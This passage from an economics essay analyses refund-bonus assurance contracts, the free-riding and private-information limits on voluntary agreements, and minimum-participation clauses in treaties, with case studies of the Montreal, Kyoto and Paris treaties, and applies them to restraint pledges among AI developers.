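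The closest experiment to a restraint pledge is about land. A developer who needs several adjoining plots can make every sale conditional on enough owners agreeing, but an owner who holds out while the others sell may get a better price later. *Breaking Ground*, a post on Tabarrok's co-written blog Marginal Revolution, summarises the experiment that he, Cason and Zubrickas published in 2026. In each round, participants decided whether to accept an offer for their asset. Sales went through only if enough participants accepted, and those who held out could earn more, so the game had the incentives of a volunteer's dilemma. If too few accepted, those who had accepted received a bonus.

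By the second half of the sessions, owners with a bonus made 35% more sales than those without and met the threshold nearly twice as often. Here signing was all or nothing, and players had an incentive to leave it to others. The result therefore suggests that bonuses can help even where free-riding is a large part of the problem, as the calculations for the mixed equilibrium also imply.

### Actors who might not want the agreement

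In the crowdfunding experiment, every project had some value for every person in the group. Tabarrok's basic contract rests on a stronger assumption, that each person is known to value the good at more than its price. Nobody can be sure that every state or company considering restraint would benefit from it. One of them may think the danger is exaggerated, or believe that it would win the race, and so would be worse off under a joint agreement even if everyone else complied.

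If each actor independently has a 90% chance of being willing to hold back when all the others do, a unanimity pledge succeeds 73% of the time with three actors and 35% of the time with ten. The pledge fails more often in a larger group because the group is more likely to include someone who does not want the agreement. Fear and free-riding do not cause these failures, since every willing actor signs.

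A small bonus leaves these figures unchanged. An unwilling actor that signs collects the bonus, F, if somebody else refuses, but suffers a loss, L, if everyone else signs and the pledge binds. If the other unwilling actors refuse, an unwilling actor in a group of ten expects that there is a 39% chance all nine others will sign, so signing is worthwhile only if F is more than about 63% of L. In a group of three, F would have to be more than four times L.

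Unwilling actors will sign for a large enough bonus because they expect the pledge to fail. With ten actors and a bonus equal to L, about a quarter of the unwilling sign in equilibrium, and the success rate rises from 35% to 46%. Part of that increase comes from pledges that bind actors who signed expecting failure and would rather not comply.

An alternative is to lower the threshold. The chance that at least nine of the ten are willing is 74%, and for at least eight it is 93%. But a lower threshold gives willing actors a reason to stay out as well, and it helps little where a single unrestrained actor could cause the disaster.

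This result depends heavily on the assumption that each actor's willingness is independent of the others'. If all ten actors form their views from the same evidence, they will tend to be willing or unwilling together. In the extreme case, where they always are, the pledge succeeds 90% of the time however many actors there are. AI developers share much of their evidence about the danger, but their positions in the race differ, so their chance of success probably lies somewhere between 90% and the figure for independent actors.

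### Why large groups raise so little money

Tabarrok also analysed a version of his contract in which nobody knows what the good is worth to anyone else. Each of N people has a private value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and signs if that value is above a cut-off W, which depends on the contract's terms.

The cut-off reveals how much money the contract can raise. A person whose value is exactly W is indifferent between signing and refusing. Signing gains this person the good only when the signature is pivotal, so the expected gain is W times the chance of being pivotal. For the person to be indifferent, this must equal what a signer expects to pay: the price times the chance of success, minus the bonus times the chance of failure. Every signer faces the same price and bonus, and so expects to pay the same amount. Adding this up over all the signers gives

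expected takings, net of bonuses = W × K × P(exactly K people sign)

The organiser's expected takings depend only on the cut-off and the threshold. Offering a larger bonus and charging a higher price therefore doesn't change the expected takings if the cut-off and the threshold stay the same.

Tabarrok found that if the good costs nothing to produce, the organiser earns most by setting the threshold at about half the group, with a cut-off of about one half. The number of signers then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N coin tosses. The chance of exactly half heads falls in proportion to 1/√N, because the likely results spread over a wider range as N grows. Multiplying N/4 by this chance gives takings of about 0.2 × √N.

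| People | Chance that exactly K sign | Expected takings | Total value of the good | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0.38 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.64 | 5 | 13% |
| 100 | 8% | 2.0 | 50 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |

A hundred times as many people therefore raise only ten times as much money. Tabarrok's paper wrongly gives the expected profit in this case as proportional to N/2. W × K grows in proportion to N, but the formula also includes the chance that exactly K people sign, which shrinks as N grows. His more general claim that profit rises with the number of people still holds.

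In this example, the contract succeeds about half the time and the bonus is about as large as the price, so in a large group the organiser pays out on failures nearly everything it collects on successes. If the good costs 0.1 per person, a fifth of its average value, the same contract covers its expected costs with ten people but loses money with a hundred.

The *Cato Unbound* essay concluded that a refund bonus solves the public good problem. Tabarrok later wrote, in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), that the mechanism can produce "some types" of public goods privately. The square-root result supports this narrower claim.

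### No voluntary scheme escapes

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that no voluntary scheme, however well designed, does better in large groups. They considered a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent of one another. Under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

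The theorem allows winners to compensate losers. Xi and Xie's *Strength in Numbers* (2021) lists three requirements for a scheme: people must have no reason to misstate their values, taking part must leave nobody worse off, and the payments collected must cover the costs. Mailath and Postlewaite's result concerns costs that grow in proportion to the number of people.

To see why agreement disappears, suppose each actor's net gain from joint restraint is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 2. The average gain is 0.5, so in a large group restraint is almost certainly worthwhile overall. Yet without compensation, the chance that all ten members of a group are willing is less than 2%. The winners could in principle pay the losers, but each actor can claim to be a loser.

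Overstating its reluctance is risky for a winner in a small group, because it might tip the decision to no, but in a large group a single actor's claim hardly ever changes the decision, so the winner has almost nothing to lose. A scheme whose decision is nearly always yes must therefore treat almost everyone as if they were the most reluctant possible actor, and pay each of them about 1. Since nobody is left to collect this money from, the scheme can balance its budget only if the decision is yes less often, and as the group grows the decision has to be no nearly every time.

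Economists express this using the virtual valuation, which is a person's value minus what the organiser has to give up to keep people with higher values from understating them. The average virtual valuation across the population equals the lowest possible value, however high the average value is. In a large group, voluntary payments therefore cannot cover a cost per person above that minimum.

A refund bonus does not remove this limit, because the budget has to cover the bonus too. Someone outside the group could pay each actor 1 to accept restraint, and everybody would then sign. But they would have to pay this subsidy when the agreement succeeds, and the total grows with every additional actor.

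### Where the limit is weaker

The theorem describes what happens as groups become very large. In a group of three, a signature is often pivotal, and the contract can raise about six times as large a share of a good's value as in a group of a hundred. Three actors can still reach agreement, though private information causes some failures, as the 73% success rate above shows.

The limit disappears if everyone's benefit is known to exceed a high enough minimum. For example, if everyone's benefit lies between 0.2 and 1.2, an organiser can require all N people to sign and charge each of them just under 0.2. Signing is then a dominant strategy for everyone, and the total collected grows in proportion to N.

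It also helps if very low values are possible but rare. In another of Tabarrok's examples, the values of a hundred people cluster in a bell curve around one half. The organiser does best by requiring all hundred signatures, with a cut-off of 0.243. Tabarrok puts the chance of success at over 99%, but that is roughly the chance that a given person signs. All hundred sign about 90% of the time. The expected takings are still about 22, eleven times as much as when values are spread evenly.

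Evidence about how much each actor stands to gain could therefore matter more for restraint than the terms of the pledge. If the danger is so great that even the most reluctant developer is clearly better off under a joint slowdown, a unanimity pledge with a small bonus should work for any number of developers. If some of them might prefer to race, adding more developers makes agreement harder, and a refund bonus helps only by leading some reluctant developers to gamble on signing.

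Provision also depends on how fast the cost of the good grows with the number of participants, n. Xi and Xie found that a suitable scheme almost certainly provides the good in a large group if its cost grows more slowly than √n, but that the chance falls to zero as the group grows if the cost grows faster. Hellwig (2003) had already shown that a large group can come close to the efficient outcome when costs do not depend on the number of participants and the efficient amount is bounded. A dike of fixed size fits this case, because enough extra residents will eventually cover its cost.

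The limit set by private information usually applies to restraint, because each additional actor that must hold back adds its own sacrifice to the total. The exception is when a few actors hold back and a great many people benefit. A large public could in principle raise enough to compensate a handful of companies for a delay, because the number of companies does not grow with the public.

The limit also depends on values being independent. Xi and Xie note that if values are correlated, and the organiser knows exactly how, a scheme described by Kosenok and Severinov in 2008 can be fully efficient. It uses each person's report to check the others. The organiser of a restraint agreement is unlikely to have anywhere near that much information, but rivals who understand each other's positions do have less room to bluff.

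An organiser may be able to exclude people who do not pay from using the good. Hellwig found that for excludable goods, the amount provided stays above some fixed fraction of the efficient amount, no matter how large the group becomes. In Tabarrok's basic contract, exclusion makes signing the dominant strategy at any threshold, because a refuser gets neither the good nor the bonus.

### Paying for a bonus on restraint

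Developers that refuse to sign a restraint pledge still benefit if it makes the world safer, but governments can exclude them from some markets. Suppose a government reserves some contracts or sales for developers that have signed, and keeps them reserved if the pledge takes effect. If that access is worth more to a developer than what it gives up under the pledge, signing is better than free-riding even when enough others have already signed. Access that signers receive only if the pledge *fails* acts as a refund bonus, so it addresses only the fear of signing for nothing.

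An advantage of market access is that holdouts bear much of its cost in lost sales, but it can persuade only companies that want to sell in that market. It would do little to persuade a Chinese developer with few American customers, for instance, unless China's government offered something similar.

A government or a foundation could instead put up cash. Under a unanimity rule with n actors, it would owe at most (n − 1) × F, since the pledge fails only if at least one actor refuses. If everyone is known to gain from the agreement, F need only exceed the cost of signing, which may be small compared with the cost of months of delay. Cason and colleagues still expect that funders may be reluctant to risk their own money.

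That reluctance can make the offer informative. *Signaling Quality* (2025) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer refund bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, so investors can treat an offer as evidence that the project is good. A government that had privately sounded out every developer could likewise show confidence by offering a large bonus. The signal would be weaker from a funder that knew no more than the developers.

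When a restraint pledge fails, the race continues, and a developer that has received a bonus can spend it on racing. Pledges to fund dikes or streetlights do not create this problem. A funder could reduce it by tying the money to safety work, but a company that would have paid for such work anyway could move its own funds elsewhere.

The bonus also requires a deadline, because signers can collect it only once the pledge has definitely failed. Many treaties stay open for ratification indefinitely, so a treaty that is short of ratifications can gain more over the years. A pledge with a bonus has to close on a fixed date, and it may then fail because one government needed another month. Extending the deadline avoids this, but signers who expect extensions will value the bonus less.

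A commenter on the LessWrong post *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warned that people with no interest in a good might pledge in the hope of a bonus, and even try to sabotage the contract so that it fails. The commenter also thought that organisers would stop offering bonuses if many contracts failed. When the actors want the agreement, people who sign for the bonus do no harm, and their signatures help to reach the required number, K. If the actors do not want it, however, Tabarrok's model has an equilibrium in which exactly K − 1 of them sign, each collects F, and nobody will provide the last signature.

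A few companies that talk to each other could arrange this. One would refuse, and the others would collect the bonuses and share them with the one that refused. To be safe under Cason and Zubrickas's condition, the total paid out on failure should not exceed what the group would gain from success. A bonus big enough to tempt the most reluctant actors may well exceed that limit.

Unwilling signers cause more trouble if the pledge takes effect when they expected it to fail. A crowdfunding site can charge people who pledged only for the bonus, because it holds their money or card details, but a developer that signed expecting failure still has its chips, its staff and its reasons to race.

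## Choosing the threshold of a treaty

No court can force a state to keep its promises, and a state can usually leave a treaty if it gives enough notice. A treaty that requires restraint therefore lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. Economists call a group of signatories a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Without a minimum-participation clause, stable coalitions tend to be small, however many states share the problem.

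### Three signatories, whatever the number of states

Suppose there are ten identical states. When one state holds back, every state, including that one, gains 1, but the state holding back also loses 2.5. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 1.5, so without an agreement none does. States that sign a treaty decide together, and hold back if this leaves them better off than doing nothing. With s signatories holding back, each would get s − 2.5, so the treaty needs at least three signatories.

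| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (they do not hold back) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

A group of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the payoff of the state that left falls from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joins the three sees its payoff fall from 3 to 1.5. Any larger group is unstable, because a member gains by leaving while the others carry on. In a group of four, for example, the payoff of a member that leaves rises from 1.5 to 3.

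The same reasoning applies to any number of states. With a hundred states, three would still sign, and the treaty would deliver 3% of the possible gain instead of 30%.

The stable number depends on the cost of restraint. If restraint cost 9.5, states would gain from it only if all ten joined. All ten would then have a reason to stay in, but each would gain just 0.5. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls the general pattern depressing: cooperation is often harder to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

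The economist Scott Barrett had examined such treaties earlier in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using two models, one of them a repeated game in which states can renegotiate. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A study by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a ten-state example from Barrett's work in which each state chooses how much pollution to cut. Without a treaty, each state cuts 40 units. Three states sign the treaty and cut 120 units each, which yields 12% of the gain from full cooperation among all ten. The number of signatories depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. In some versions every state signs, but when there are many states, this happens only if cooperation would add very little.

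One remedy is to demand less of each signatory. In the FAO's example, signatories make the cuts that are best for the group. Each signatory's cut therefore grows as more states join, which makes leaving more attractive. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, assumes instead that signatories count only a fraction of the benefit their cuts bring to the group. If that fraction is 35% in the FAO's example, all ten states sign and none gains by leaving. Each cuts 140 units, compared with 400 under full cooperation, and together they get nearly half of the possible gain.

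But modest targets don't remove the group-size effect. With a hundred states, the largest cut that keeps every state in the treaty is still below 150 units each, while full cooperation would require 4,000 each. The treaty then achieves about 5% of the possible gain. A modest target is also hard to set for a ban, because a state either holds back or doesn't.

### Requiring all ten

If the treaty in the first example binds nobody until all ten states have ratified it, a state that signs can expect 7.5 when the others sign too. Its payoff from refusing depends on how the other nine respond.

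| Response of the other nine | The refusing state gets |
|---|---|
| They let the treaty lapse | 0 |
| They fall back to a group of three | 3 |
| They go ahead without it | 9 |

Signing is better than the first two outcomes, so the clause works even if a refusal would lead to a small treaty among three of the others. The clause fails if the other nine would lower the threshold to nine. They have good reason to do so, because going ahead gives each of them 6.5 and letting the treaty lapse gives them nothing.

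The third assessment report of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, accepts that a threat to do nothing without full participation could be an important incentive to join a treaty, but concludes that the threat won't be credible in the vast majority of cases.

The nine might not hold together, of course. Each of them would get 8 by leaving if the other eight carried on. If departures continued until only three members were left, the first state to refuse would end up with 3 and regret it. But states that look ahead may stop sooner. In a group of six, each member gets 3.5. If members expect one departure to set off others until three remain, leaving is worth only 3, so they stay. A group of nine holds together for the same reason, because a departure would shrink it to six, and 6.5 inside is better than 6 outside. The tenth state can foresee this, stay out and collect 9. (The result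 is sensitive to the numbers: if there were only nine states in all, the same reasoning would keep every one of them in.)

Repeated dealings may not make the threat believable. In theory, patient players who expect to meet again can sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. But Barrett argues that this result assumes the parties cannot renegotiate, and real treaty members often do. When renegotiation is possible, the result still holds with two players but may fail with three or more.

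Alternatively, a few states could commit to staying in the treaty and pay the others to join. Finus traces this idea to several papers, including one by Carraro and Siniscalco from 1993. In the ten-state example, each outsider that joins loses 1.5 but gives each of three committed states a gain of 1. The three could pay all seven outsiders 1.5 each and still have 4 each instead of 0.5. The seven would get 9 each, though, so every committed state would rather be one of the states paid to join. According to Finus, Carraro and Siniscalco themselves pointed out that such a commitment is incompatible with the idea of a self-enforcing treaty.

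### When a refusal is still risky

A state deciding whether to refuse can't be sure what the others will do. If the other nine will either go ahead without it or let the treaty lapse, refusing is in its interest only if the chance of their going ahead is above 83%. To go ahead, the nine would have to agree on new terms and ratify them, and each could take the opportunity to stay out too. The threat to let the treaty lapse can therefore work without being fully credible, as long as it leaves real doubt about whether the nine would go ahead.

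*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested what happens when everyone knows in advance that the threshold will fall. Students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, they had 20 units to keep or put into a common fund, and every unit in the fund paid 0.4 to each player. Players who joined an agreement had to contribute all 20 units if it took effect. If all four joined, each earned 32. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned 24 and the outsider earned 44.

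| Rule | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds with all four in it | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three must join | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The known fallback reduced full participation, as the credibility objection implies, but all four players still joined in 35% of rounds, and contributions were not significantly lower than under the strict rule. Starting with a threshold of three was clearly worse and did not produce more agreements.

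The fallback also worked badly. After failing to reach unanimity, groups reached an agreement on the second try only about three times in ten. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the first failure as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride, and became less willing to join. At that success rate, a player gained little by refusing, even if certain to be the one left out. Governments have much more at stake than students do, and may be more willing to salvage a treaty among nine states out of ten. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that the others will go ahead after one refuses.

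Negotiators can depend less on the threat if they make staying outside unattractive. Suppose each signatory stops trading with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.35 per signatory as a result. If four others have joined, a state gets 2.5 by joining and 2.6 by staying out. If five have joined, it gets 3.5 by joining and 3.25 by staying out, and the advantage of joining grows with each additional signatory. Barrett observes that such sanctions make participation resemble a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do.

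A threshold of six would then be enough to get all ten states to join. If one of the first six refused and the other five went ahead, the one that refused would be worse off, so nobody has to believe that the treaty would lapse. The clause only has to protect early signatories until enough states have joined.

This may help to explain why, as the IPCC also observes, treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum. The IPCC gives this surplus as a further reason why the clause cannot deter free-riding, since a state can then leave without ending the treaty. But if joining is worthwhile once enough others have joined, one would expect states to keep joining after the minimum is reached.

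The example assumes that sanctions do not hurt the countries that impose them, but they often hurt both sides. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions severe enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and could start a trade war. The credibility problem then applies to the sanctions instead of the threshold.

### Why states set the number below full participation

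*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) assumes that all players expect to be equally likely to become members. If negotiators in the ten-state example could make any threshold credible, each state's expected payoff from a threshold of k would then be k − 2.5 × k/10, or 0.75k. This is highest when k is ten, so all ten states would vote to require full participation.

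The answer changes if restraint by only some of the states achieves the full benefit. If restraint by more than five states adds nothing, a higher threshold only makes more states sacrifice for no gain. Ten identical states would then choose a threshold of five and accept that the other five will free-ride.

All states may agree to a minimum-participation clause even when some of them do not intend to sign the treaty. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, explained why with a three-stage model. States first set the minimum number of signatories, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much to emit. In equilibrium, some states sign and others don't, and the clause keeps the signatories in the treaty.

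In the ten-state example, such a state gets 3 as an outsider if there is no clause, and 8 if a clause holds eight others together. The clause constrains it only if too few others sign, since its own signature may then be needed to reach the threshold. A state confident of staying out would most like a threshold of nine, and would prefer eight to ten because ten would force it to take part for 7.5. Would-be free-riders therefore have reason to want a threshold that is high but still lets them stay out.

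Negotiators may also set a lower threshold because they can't be sure that every state is willing. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents minimum-participation clauses as a response to this uncertainty. In the earlier example, ten states are each independently 90% likely to be willing. Lowering the threshold by one state makes success more likely but gives up that state's restraint. The table compares these two effects, assuming that the willing states can agree on which of them will sign, so that exactly the required number hold back.

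| Threshold | Chance that enough states are willing | Average payoff per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 74% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.6 |
| 7 | 99% | 5.2 |

Eight is the best choice here. With a hundred states, the best threshold is about 84, and enough states are willing 98% of the time. A treaty among more states is safer in this respect because the willing share varies less in a larger group. This result depends on the willing states agreeing on who signs. If each decides separately whether to leave it to the others, they face the same difficulty as in the signing game without named signers.

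Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, study the choice of threshold when states differ and any of them may join. When states differ in size, a simple count of members can be a poor rule. Suppose one of the ten states is so large that its restraint is worth 5 to everybody, while that of each other state is worth 1. The nine small states can meet a threshold of nine without the large one, yet they supply only 64% of the total restraint. A clause that requires 75% of the total cannot take effect without the large state, which can then no longer free-ride on the others. But the large state also gains a veto, which it can use to hold out for better terms.

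### Players who would rather have no agreement

McEvoy and colleagues tested how people choose a threshold, using 72 participants in groups of six that stayed together for twenty rounds. In each round, players first voted on how many members an agreement would need. They could see how the others were leaning, and the most popular number became the threshold. They then had a minute to decide whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused, so a player knew when the outcome depended on them.

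Each player started a round with 10 units. If enough players joined, each member contributed all 10, and each member's contribution gave the players an average of 4.5 units each. In half of the groups, all six players' contributions had this benefit, so the best outcome was for everyone to join. In the other half, contributions after the third were worth nothing.

| | All six needed | Only three needed |
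|---|---|---|
| Group chose the best threshold | 72% of rounds | 49% of rounds |
| Agreement formed once the group had chosen it | 95% | 47% |
| Best-sized agreement formed, all rounds | 68% | 23% |
| Share of the possible gain obtained | 80% | 32% |

When the group needed everyone, players with the clause earned 87.5% of the maximum, compared with 60.5% in a similar experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl in 2009. In that earlier experiment, players decided whether to join, and the members then voted on whether to contribute, with no chosen threshold. Gerber and colleagues note that most of the agreements formed in the earlier experiment also included everyone.

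When the threshold was three members, groups often failed to form an agreement that would have benefited every player. Members of a three-player agreement earned 13.5 on average and outsiders earned 23.5, while players earned 10 if there was no agreement. The last player who could complete the agreement therefore gave up 3.5 by refusing to join. Groups that had chosen a threshold of three failed to reach it 31 times, and in 18 of those cases the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

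McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than others. At these payoffs, a player refuses if each unit of their average shortfall from the other five bothers them as much as losing about 0.6 units of their own. Such a player may still vote for a threshold of three, hoping to be one of the outsiders.

Some groups prevented free-riding by requiring all six players to join, even though three would have been enough. They chose this threshold in 26% of rounds and usually met it. Each player then earned 13.5, the same as a member of a three-player treaty, so the three extra contributions benefited nobody and only kept three players from earning 23.5 by staying out.

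Gerber and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their own experiment. Under the three-of-four rule, three-player agreements with one free-rider formed in 35% of rounds, which they took as evidence that few people are strongly averse to inequality. The results of the two experiments differ less than the interpretations. About the same degree of aversion to inequality would make a player refuse in either game, and groups with a threshold of three, which left room for free-riders, reached it less than half the time in both experiments (44% in one and 47% in the other).

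McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some treaties may have inefficiently high thresholds to limit what free-riders can gain. The pressure for a high threshold is likely to be stronger among military or commercial rivals, because an outsider that gains while the others hold back may also become a threat to them.

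## Entry-into-force clauses in the ozone, climate and nuclear-test treaties

States usually join a treaty in two steps. A government signs to show that it accepts the text, and ratifies later, often after a vote in its parliament. Ratification is the binding step, so it corresponds to signing an assurance contract. The minimum-participation clause determines when the treaty enters into force and its duties begin.

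The table compares five treaties whose entry-into-force clauses specify a number of ratifications, a share of the activity that causes the problem, or a list of states that must ratify.

| Treaty | Design | Clause | Date met | Pivotal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Seas Treaty (2023) | Head count | 60 ratifications | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Weighted share | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | December 1988 | The US and the European Community |
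| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | Weighted share | 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | 18 November 2004 | Russia, once the US had refused |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Weighted share | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of world emissions | 5 October 2016 | No single state |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Named states | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Not met | Each of the 44 |

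These treaties also require very different sacrifices, so the clauses alone can't explain why some took effect within two years and one has not taken effect in thirty.

### Montreal's threshold, trade limits and payments

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, published on the UN Environment Programme's website, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it by then. Otherwise it would enter into force 90 days after they met those conditions. Because the clause used a past year, no state could increase its share of the total by consuming more while others were deciding whether to ratify.

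The United States and the European Community each accounted for roughly 30% of consumption. In practice, reaching two-thirds required both, because if either had stayed out, nearly every other state would have had to ratify, and many poorer states were in no hurry. The US ratified in April 1988 and the Community in mid-December, two weeks before the deadline. By 1 January the ratifiers accounted for more than four-fifths of consumption.

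The original Montreal Protocol required each party to hold its CFC consumption at or below the 1986 level from July 1989, with larger cuts to follow in the 1990s (FCDO, 1990). Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a party could not meet its limit by importing what it no longer made.

The threshold probably did little to persuade the richest states. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other states joined, or $1.4 trillion if the US acted alone. Even in the second case, the cost was less than 2% of the benefit, so the US government had little reason to fear acting alone. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that the cuts states made in the late 1980s looked like the ones they would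 have chosen without a treaty.

Chemical companies, by contrast, bore the costs and feared foreign rivals. The clause at least assured American producers that the protocol would not restrict them until most of the world market faced the same limits.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributes much of the protocol's wide membership to its limits on trade with outsiders. Within a year of entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from states that had not joined. Later, they also had to restrict exports to those states and imports of products that contained the chemicals. As in the example of trade sanctions among ten states, each new member made joining more attractive to those still outside.

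The threshold made this threat stronger. A trade ban by a few small countries would have hurt mainly those countries, but the protocol could not enter into force until its parties accounted for most of the world's consumption. Outsiders therefore knew from the start that they would lose access to most of the market.

Even so, China and India stayed out at first. Both had large home markets and expected to need many more refrigerators. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund that would pay poorer members' costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large states such as these two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. (The amended treaty, which Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) reproduces, also has an article on the transfer of technology.)

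The threshold can't have drawn in China and India, because other countries had already met it. They could have enjoyed a thicker ozone layer without giving up anything, and only payments and trade limits changed that. It is harder to say which mattered more. Both governments had known about the trade limits since 1987 and joined only after the promise of money, but the limits were just beginning to take effect, and parties seldom had to use them. Murdoch and Sandler's argument applies to the early cuts by rich states but doesn't explain why almost every state later joined.

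### Kyoto and the price of Russia's ratification

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states but not those of poorer ones. The UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* gives the text of the entry-into-force clause, Article 25, and the date each state ratified the treaty.

The number of ratifications turned out to be a weak test, because most of the first 55 states to ratify had promised no emissions cuts, so ratifying required very little of them. Iceland was the 55th, on 23 May 2002, according to *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. By the UN's dates, only three of the 55, Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland, had accepted a limit on their emissions. Together they had produced 2.5% of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide in 1990.

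The Kyoto Protocol's second condition required ratification by industrialized states that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol* (1997) lists each state's share in a table, which can be used to calculate how much would remain if particular states stayed out.

| | Share of 1990 emissions | Remaining if it alone stays out | Remaining if it and the US stay out |
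|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | 63.9% | – |
| The 15 EU members of the time | 24.2% | 75.8% | 39.7% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 82.6% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% | 97.9% | 61.8% |

The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause looked safe in 1997 because no single state could block it. The US signed in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. Without the US, the protocol could enter into force only if any other absent states accounted for less than nine percentage points of the emissions counted. Russia alone accounted for almost twice that, while Japan's share was just too small to block the protocol. Australia did not ratify until 2007, and without it Japan and even Germany became necessary too.

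Germany ratified in May 2002 along with the rest of the EU, and Japan followed four days later. The total stood at 44.4% when Switzerland ratified in July 2003, and it stayed there for sixteen months. During that time, the states that had ratified had no obligations, as the clause was designed to ensure, but unlike Russia, which had not yet ratified, they had given up their bargaining power.

Russia had already used its position once, at talks in Marrakesh in late 2001, when the other parties raised the amount of carbon absorbed by forests that Russia could count towards its target from about 18 to 33 million tonnes a year. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from April 2004 described Kyoto as a "big, valuable card" in Russia's talks with the EU about joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). It suggested a natural compromise in which Russia would raise its domestic gas prices by about 20% a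 year for five or six years.

A month later the EU agreed to support Russia's entry. According to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004), the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia promised in return to move ahead with ratification. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* quotes President Vladimir Putin as telling reporters that "the EU has met us halfway" and that this was bound to help Kyoto. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later.

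The concessions may not have been decisive, since Russia had other reasons to ratify. Its limit equalled its 1990 emissions, and the collapse of Soviet industry had left its emissions about a third below that level. It therefore had nothing to cut and could hope to sell its unused allowance to other states. The case is awkward for threshold clauses because other governments made concessions to secure a ratification that the treaty needed to enter into force but that reduced no emissions.

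Entry into force did not keep every state to its promise. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, let its emissions rise far above its limit, and announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found that all 36 states that remained bound by targets met them, though nine did so only with allowances or credits from abroad. The protocol has 192 parties, but many, including China and India, have no emission limits, and the United States never joined.

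The Doha Amendment, which set the Kyoto Protocol's next round of targets for 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties. It did not reach that threshold until October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it covered, so the targets were almost irrelevant as law. The EU had pursued its target for all eight years without waiting for the other parties.

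### Paris in less than a year

The Paris Agreement's clause resembles Kyoto's but counts the emissions of all states. Governments adopted the text on 12 December 2015 and met the threshold on 5 October 2016, less than ten months later, whereas meeting Kyoto's threshold took almost seven years.

No single state could block the Paris Agreement's entry into force. In the figures the UN published for this purpose, China had 20% of emissions and the United States 18%. If both had refused to join, the agreement could have reached the required 55% only if countries with almost all the remaining emissions joined. The two governments avoided that risk by joining on the same day, 3 September 2016. India followed on 2 October, and the EU and several of its members brought the total past 55% on 5 October.

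A large part of the explanation is that joining requires little of each party. Each party chooses its own emissions target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. Its firm duties are mostly to set targets, report on them and replace them every five years. The absence of binding limits also allowed President Barack Obama to accept the agreement without asking the Senate, where a treaty with such limits would have had little chance. Kyoto gives some support to this explanation, because the states that joined it first were overwhelmingly those that had promised no cuts.

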